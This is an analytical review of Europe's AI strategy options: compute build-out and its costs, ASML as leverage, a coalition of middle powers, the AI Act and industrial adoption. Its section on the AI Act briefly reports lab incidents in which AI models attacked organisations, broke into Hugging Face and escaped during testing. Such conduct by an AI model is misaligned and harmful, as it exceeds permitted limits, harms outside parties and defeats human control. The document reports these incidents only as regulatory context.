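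*Europe 2031* proposes that Europe rely on leverage, the ability to withhold something that another power needs. Europe would host far more data centres, protect its place in the chip supply chain and use both to bargain for guaranteed access to American models. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues for protecting the leverage Europe has through ASML, the German optics and laser makers Zeiss and TRUMPF, and the Belgian research centre imec. Protecting them is much cheaper than copying the rest of the chip industry. The Centre estimates that raising Europe's share of chip production to 20% would take over €250 billion and still leave it dependent on foreign designs, packaging or materials.

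A third group wants Europe and other middle powers to agree on rules. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (May 2026), written by the law professor Pierre Larouche for the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls this a "credible countermodel" to the United States and China. In the paper's best case, many companies sell similar AI, so no supplier can dictate terms.

Europe could also do without a frontier model and try to use AI unusually well. Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion provides the theory behind this approach. Kaltheuner comes closest to arguing for it, although she recommends no single route. She suggests that Europe could train smaller models or adapt open-weight ones that are already close to the frontier. If most hospitals and factories don't need the best model, a country that reorganises around a good one could do very well.

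*Europe 2031* combines leverage with a coalition of middle powers and industrial AI, and gives up on frontier models.

### Frontier models made in Europe

Even supporters of a CERN for AI doubt it could match the leading companies, and want it mainly to work out how to make AI trustworthy. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a December 2025 report by the Centre for Future Generations with RAND Europe, put European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. By September 2026 Mistral's best model was about 16 months behind the American frontier on Epoch AI's scores.

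A European third path would require, among other things, more money for AI companies. European companies received only 6% of the venture capital that went into AI start-ups worldwide in 2023, and EU pension funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, about a hundredth of the American share. The cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year.

A European third path would also require more compute. *Europe 2031* forecasts that, by default, the United States will have about 12 times as much AI compute as Europe in 2031. Even if the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, this gap alone would put Europe about 29 months behind the United States. If Europe tripled its share, as *Europe 2031* proposes, the American advantage would shrink to about four to one and the delay to 16 months. Copying would shorten both delays, as it does for China.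 But European developers would control only part of the compute in Europe, because American companies would own much of it and customers would use most of it.

The chips would be American too. An order like the one in June 2026, which cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, could not cut off access to a European model. But Washington could cap exports of the new chips its successor would need, as the Biden administration planned to do.

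### The compute target for 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts 373 GW of AI compute worldwide in 2031, about 12 times as much as at the start of 2026. It projects that growth will slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV machines.

The final version of the forecast, from June 2026, puts European compute at almost 21 GW in 2031 if policy stays as it is, or 5.6% of the world total. A draft had put it at about 17.5 GW. Nearly all of the increase is in France, which goes from about 4 GW (24% of European compute) in the draft to about 8 GW (37%) in the final version. Both versions assume that most announced projects go ahead, so a few cancellations in one country could undo the revision.

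The paper's target for Europe is 15%, or 56 GW, which is 35 GW more than Europe is on course for. Europe would have to multiply its compute by 28 in about five years, from the roughly 2 GW the paper forecasts for the end of 2026. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031, and only if Europe had made the decision in 2026.

Building in Europe would not increase the world's supply of chips, because the supply chain already runs close to its limit. Most of Europe's gain would probably come from the American share, which would fall by about nine percentage points. China would lose about 1.5 points, and countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would lose a little.

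The capacity Europe needs for a 15% share depends on how much the rest of the world builds. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) forecasts nearly 350 GW of data centres of every kind worldwide by 2035. *Europe 2031* forecasts more than that for AI alone, four years earlier. If the world had only 140 GW of AI compute in 2031, the 21 GW already planned in Europe would meet the target, though developers would probably cancel some of those projects too if the boom were slower.

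### What the target would cost

McKinsey's *The role of power in unlocking the European AI revolution* says that raising Europe's data-centre capacity from 10 GW to 35 GW by 2030 will cost more than $250–300 billion, excluding power stations. That is $10–12 billion per added gigawatt, which probably covers buildings, cooling and electrical equipment but not the chips. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. Assuming a rough price of $40,000 for each, including its server, the chips would add about $36 billion per gigawatt.

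Kaltheuner says investors may put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure worldwide by 2031, and *Europe 2031* expects the world to add 343 GW. The middle row of the table instead divides the first figure by the second.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost per GW | 35 GW beyond current plans | All 54 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's figure, probably without chips | $10–12 billion | $350–420 billion | $540–650 billion |
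| World investment divided by new capacity | $12–23 billion | $420–810 billion | $0.65–1.2 trillion |
| McKinsey's figure plus chips | $46–48 billion | $1.6–1.7 trillion | $2.5–2.6 trillion |

The gap between the rows casts some doubt on the forecast. At $46–48 billion per gigawatt, the world's new capacity would cost about $16 trillion, at least twice the investment Kaltheuner cites. Either a gigawatt of chips will become much cheaper or the world will build far less than 373 GW.

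Running the *Europe 2031* target of 56 GW continuously would take about 490 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. McKinsey's figures imply that existing European data centres run at about 70% of capacity on average, which would reduce the total to about 350 TWh. Clean Energy Wire's *EU’s AI data centre ambitions could put climate targets at risk* reports an estimate that the EU's existing plans could use up to 168 TWh in 2030, or about 5% of EU consumption. The *Europe 2031* target would need two to three times as much. S&P Global's *European data center power demand to double by 2030, straining grids* (2025) projects that all of Europe's data centres will draw 36 GW in 2030, and the target is about one and a half times that.

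Expensive electricity is probably a smaller obstacle than slow grid connections. In 2023 European industry paid 158% more for power than American industry did. If a one-gigawatt data centre paid an extra €50 per megawatt-hour, running it all year would cost about €440 million more than in the United States. If its chips cost $36 billion and last five years, that is over $7 billion a year, and the more expensive electricity would add about 7% to that.

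The Centre for Future Generations cites permitting times of more than 48 months for data centres, so a company that applied in December 2026 might have to wait until the end of 2030 to start building. For new power plants, it cites five to nine years for permits and grid connections. The Centre proposes special compute zones where approval takes months, preferably at closing coal plants, whose grid connections can carry 500–1,000 MW. Europe would need 35 to 70 such sites for the extra 35 GW. *From Chips to Grids*, published by interface, warns that a single large AI cluster can draw hundreds of megawatts from a power system already under strain.

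### What the EU has funded

European leaders have announced large sums. Ember's *Grids for data centres* lists the €109 billion that President Emmanuel Macron announced for France and the EU's €200 billion InvestAI fund, which is largely repackaged money.

The most concrete part is a plan for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for developing advanced AI. The EU opened bidding for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the EU and its member states together aim to provide over €10 billion and expect this to attract another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American.

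The full €30 billion is worth about $34 billion at the exchange rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That would pay for about 3 GW of data centres without chips, or 0.7 GW with them. If all of InvestAI went to data centres, it would pay for about 20 GW without chips, or 5 GW with them. Roland Berger expects the largest cloud companies to spend close to $750 billion in 2026 alone.

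The Commission also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, which its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would help to achieve. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), Europe's share of the world's data centres fell from over 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024. Tripling capacity in six years means growing by 20% a year. That would win back some of the lost share if Roland Berger is right about world growth, but would not come near the *Europe 2031* target. Kaltheuner points out that the Commission's target lumps together AI compute and ordinary cloud services, which use different hardware.

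The technology-sovereignty package of 2026, which Europe 2031 calls "too little, too late", would reserve some sensitive public work for European suppliers. This could give European cloud companies badly needed customers. Kaltheuner describes a trap in which these companies can't justify buying AI chips without demand, while customers go to American companies because the European ones have no chips.

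### Whose models the data centres would run

*Europe 2031* expects taxpayers to cover only part of the cost. American cloud companies would help build the data centres, which would stay under European jurisdiction, and Europe would get guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. Kaltheuner thinks the companies would ask for a lot: tax breaks, looser environmental rules and priority access to electricity.

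She also asks what the capacity is for. Its proposed size is based on expected huge demand for American frontier models, so Europe would be building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". If models became cheap and interchangeable, Europe would have paid dearly for access it could have had anyway.

She does not trust the guarantee either. In the paper's own scenario, Washington rations AI as a routine response to scarcity, and no contract stops it. The June 2026 order supports her view, because the government issued it even though it cost an American company sales worldwide. American owners of European data centres would lobby against a cut-off, but that might not be enough to prevent one.

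The comparison with a car factory is a little unfair, because the same chips can run any large model. If Washington cut off access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a European government that could keep the data centres running could switch them to open-weight models. The build-out is therefore better insurance if open-weight models remain available. In the *Europe 2031* scenario, Washington and Beijing ban open-weight models, which would leave Europe with many chips but few models to run on them.

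### ASML as leverage

Europe's strongest leverage is ASML, which can refuse to sell EUV machines and can withhold spare parts, maintenance and software updates for those it has already delivered. The Centre for Future Generations prefers graduated smaller measures, such as excluding a country's companies from European research programmes or restricting intellectual property licences, so that Europe has options between doing nothing and stopping the world's chip production.

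Withholding new EUV machines would hurt chipmakers only slowly, because new machines take time to install and existing ones would keep working. *Europe 2031* estimates that the 700 or so machines in use by 2031 could make enough chips for 780–870 GW of AI between 2026 and 2031. The AI chips in its forecast would use only about two-fifths of that capacity, and much of the rest goes into phones and other products. Chipmakers could therefore move some machines from phone chips to AI chips, at least until memory or packaging ran short. Refusing to maintain existing machines would do more damage, and sooner, but it would still take longer to have an effect than Washington's withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which happened overnight.

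ASML also depends on the United States. The light sources for its EUV machines come from Cymer, a San Diego company that it bought in 2013. That helps Washington control ASML's exports through the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that it would be much harder for the Netherlands to replace American markets and components than for the United States to manage without Dutch consent.

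The record so far favours Washington. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, American officials persuaded the Dutch prime minister in 2019 not to renew a licence to sell EUV machines to China, before ASML had delivered any there. In April 2026 members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would also ban exports to China of older deep ultraviolet machines. Silicon Canals reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt the same controls, after which Washington could impose them through the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

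Europe could use the older machines to bargain with Beijing instead. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has suggested that Europe restrict sales of them if China cuts off rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML is one of three companies that can make advanced machines of this kind, so the threat would work best if Japan, home of the other two, joined in. The threat would fail if the Netherlands had already given up those sales to please Washington.

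National governments decide on export licences, whoever the target is, so the Dutch government would have to take the risk while the other 26 member states shared the benefit. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to make these decisions by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It also proposes a fund to compensate companies for lost sales. The Netherlands would first have to agree to give up its control, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

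The EU already has an anti-coercion instrument, which lets it answer economic pressure with measures such as tariffs and trade restrictions. Innovation Origins traces the idea to 2018, when Donald Trump threatened European companies that traded with Iran. Using the instrument requires a qualified majority, and governments that rely on American troops or gas have reason to vote against it. The CFG and RAND Europe report concludes that ASML gives Europe leverage in theory but much less in practice. This leverage may work best as a deterrent, since an American president who cut off Europe could not be sure how the Dutch would respond.

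### A coalition of middle powers

CERRE sorts governments by how tightly the state controls AI and by how few companies hold power over it. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's aims, and CERRE thinks the Trump administration is moving the same way. CERRE advises the EU to join countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore in regulating moderately and keeping the market open to many suppliers. It advises against imitating China or the US because the Commission has little role in national security and Europe is bad at growing companies like OpenAI.

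The EU would contribute competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest technology platforms. Most middle powers have nothing as strong. Open-weight models and shared technical standards would make it easier for customers to change suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, although its call for more competition goes against their interests. Its call for moderate regulation suits them.

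The countermodel depends on AI becoming a commodity, which CERRE considers plausible but not certain. Although competition law can stop a cloud company from tying customers to one model, it can't create a rival to a model that is a year ahead of all others.

A coalition could also bargain, and *Europe 2031* proposes that the Netherlands, Germany and France lead a small group with Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so a joint refusal by South Korea and the Netherlands would be far harder to get round than a Dutch refusal alone. But South Korea and Japan rely on American troops to defend them, and Washington would surely offer each of them a separate deal, much as it favours a few close allies in the *Europe 2031* story.

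Kaltheuner also argues that the partners would compete for the same chips, because every gigawatt of data-centre capacity that Europe attracts is one that another country does not get. South Korea has announced at least 4 GW of large data centres and Canada 3.6 GW. The authors expect Europe's gain to come mainly from the United States, but the US government is best placed to prevent that.

The coalition may be more useful as a go-between, as the EU is in the Centre for Future Generations' "Multipolar world". European inspectors, working in secure data centres on neutral ground, could check whether both superpowers were keeping to an AI agreement, much as the Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. This only works if both superpowers want an agreement, and it takes technical skill that Europe is short of. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* puts the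 funding of the EU's AI Office at €46 million, against £100 million for the UK AI Security Institute.

### The AI Act and the European market

The EU can already set conditions for selling AI to its about 440 million consumers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of annual sales. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, so its largest possible fine would be around $1.2 billion.

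The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. In October it asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about Claude's attacks on three organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission would say only that it was assessing the replies.

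Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how lawyers disputed its reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption protects the companies, the EU will have authority over the models they sell but very little over the experiments that may be most dangerous.

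Restricting a model's access to the market is a stronger threat than a fine. But if the Commission banned a leading American model, European companies would lose access to it, as they did in June, and Washington might retaliate. The threat becomes more believable as substitutes improve, so good open-weight models would strengthen the regulator's bargaining position as well as customers'.

In milder cases the market already works in Europe's favour. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, partly because one European standard is easier to meet than 27 national ones. Europe can have this influence without a frontier model of its own, but only if companies want European customers enough to accept the rules. The EU has been loosening some of those rules. In May 2026 the member states and the European Parliament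 agreed on a package of changes to the AI Act that delays the requirements for high-risk uses.

### Jobs, taxes and factories

*Europe 2031* recommends Denmark's "flexicurity" system, in which employers can dismiss people fairly easily and the state pays for generous income support and retraining. This could let companies reorganise around AI without individual workers bearing the whole burden. Denmark also leads the EU in business use of AI, though other advantages, such as good digital public services, may also help explain its lead.

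Kaltheuner objects that the public would give up protections while AI companies and their shareholders took the profits. The authors say gains should be shared fairly, but she notes that they recommend no tax to bring this about. A country that copied Denmark's easy dismissals without its income support would be leaving out the expensive part of the Danish system.

Paying for the other half could be difficult. Suppose a European call centre spends €4 million a year on wages and the state collects 40% of that, or €1.6 million. If the company replaces its staff with an American AI service that costs €1 million, its profit rises by €3 million, and a 25% corporate tax on the increase brings in €750,000. The state loses more than half of the revenue it collected on the wages, and it also has to support the former staff. These rates are illustrative, but European governments generally tax work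 more heavily than profits. The Centre for Future Generations wants finance ministries to plan for this now but offers no easy solution.

Europe's best prospects in industry may lie in knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, an experienced machine operator can often hear that a tool is about to fail. The Centre suggests recording such expertise and turning it into training material for industrial AI, so that foreign developers need European factories as partners. The EU's Apply AI programme offers €1 billion across eleven sectors, mostly to help them adopt AI rather than to build European AI suppliers.

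Amazon already has more than a million industrial robots and also rents out the computers that European robot companies may use to run their software. Kaltheuner therefore doubts that Europe can lead in industrial AI while becoming more dependent on American clouds. China can make robots more cheaply, which is at least as serious a problem.

Approving AI faster would cost much less. In January 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced "EU Inc", a legal form that would let a founder register a company online within 48 hours under one set of rules. The Centre wants member states to go further and accept each other's approvals, so that a hospital in France could use a medical AI that German regulators had already checked. This would help European companies wherever the underlying model was made.

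### Policies meant to work in every future

Since nobody knows which of these assumptions will hold, the Centre for Future Generations looked for policies worth having in all five of its scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off. Seven of its staff scored more than forty proposals for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and usefulness in each scenario. They kept twenty, including the compute zones, the CERN for AI and a coalition of "bridge powers".

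Seven colleagues at one think tank probably share some blind spots. A "robust" proposal can also be more useful in some scenarios than in others. For instance, the Centre rates partnerships with industry as less relevant in a take-off, because automation might bypass them. It says governments should not pick and choose, because the proposals depend on one another. Yet it gives three of them, on capital markets, taxes and dependence on foreign energy and materials, its lowest mark for political feasibility. If the programme works only as a whole, failure to adopt those three could make all of it fail.

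Some of the proposals are clearly worth adopting on their own. AI safety research and the use of AI to defend hospitals and power grids against hackers score highest for both urgency and feasibility. Hiring AI experts at close to industry pay is also very urgent. Dutch advisers spent three and a half years on a 500-page report about AI that came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models. These measures cost little compared with 35 GW of data centres, and they would benefit Europe even if *Europe 2031* turned out to be wrong.

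In a RAND Europe and CFG report, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) recommend that Europe make a plan before any large commitment. They want the Commission's president to order an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally ready within six months, and present it to the heads of government. It would establish which AI Europe can buy, which it must control and what it should build. *Europe 2031*, published later, sets out what Europe should do with much more confidence. Both works find Europe weak, but Daan Juijn and Michiel Bakker worked on both, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

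### What each path assumes

The four programmes depend on different assumptions about the leaders' advantage and how fast AI spreads. Leverage is worthwhile mainly if American models stay far ahead, whereas the other three work best if they don't.

| Path | What it requires | Lead time it assumes | Diffusion it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European frontier models | Far more capital and compute under European control, top researchers and a steady supply of American chips | Short enough for a late starter to catch up | Slow enough for Europe to arrive late and still find customers | AI-automated research that keeps the leaders accelerating, or American caps on chips |
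| Leverage through the supply chain | Dutch willingness to use ASML, EU backing, and about 35 GW beyond current plans | Long, so that access to American models is worth paying for | Fast, so that losing access does serious harm | American pressure on the Netherlands, a substitute for ASML, or a guarantee that Washington ignores |
| Countermodel with middle powers | Compatible rules, strong competition law and partners that refuse separate deals | Short enough for several suppliers to remain interchangeable | Broad, with AI as an ordinary input for most companies | One supplier far ahead of the rest, or American offers that split the group |
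| Adoption and industrial AI | Retraining, income support, skilled engineers, usable factory data and freedom to change suppliers | A year or so, provided that older models remain good enough | Gradual, and limited mainly by skills and organisation | The end of open-weight models, a frontier that makes older models useless, or customers locked in to American clouds |
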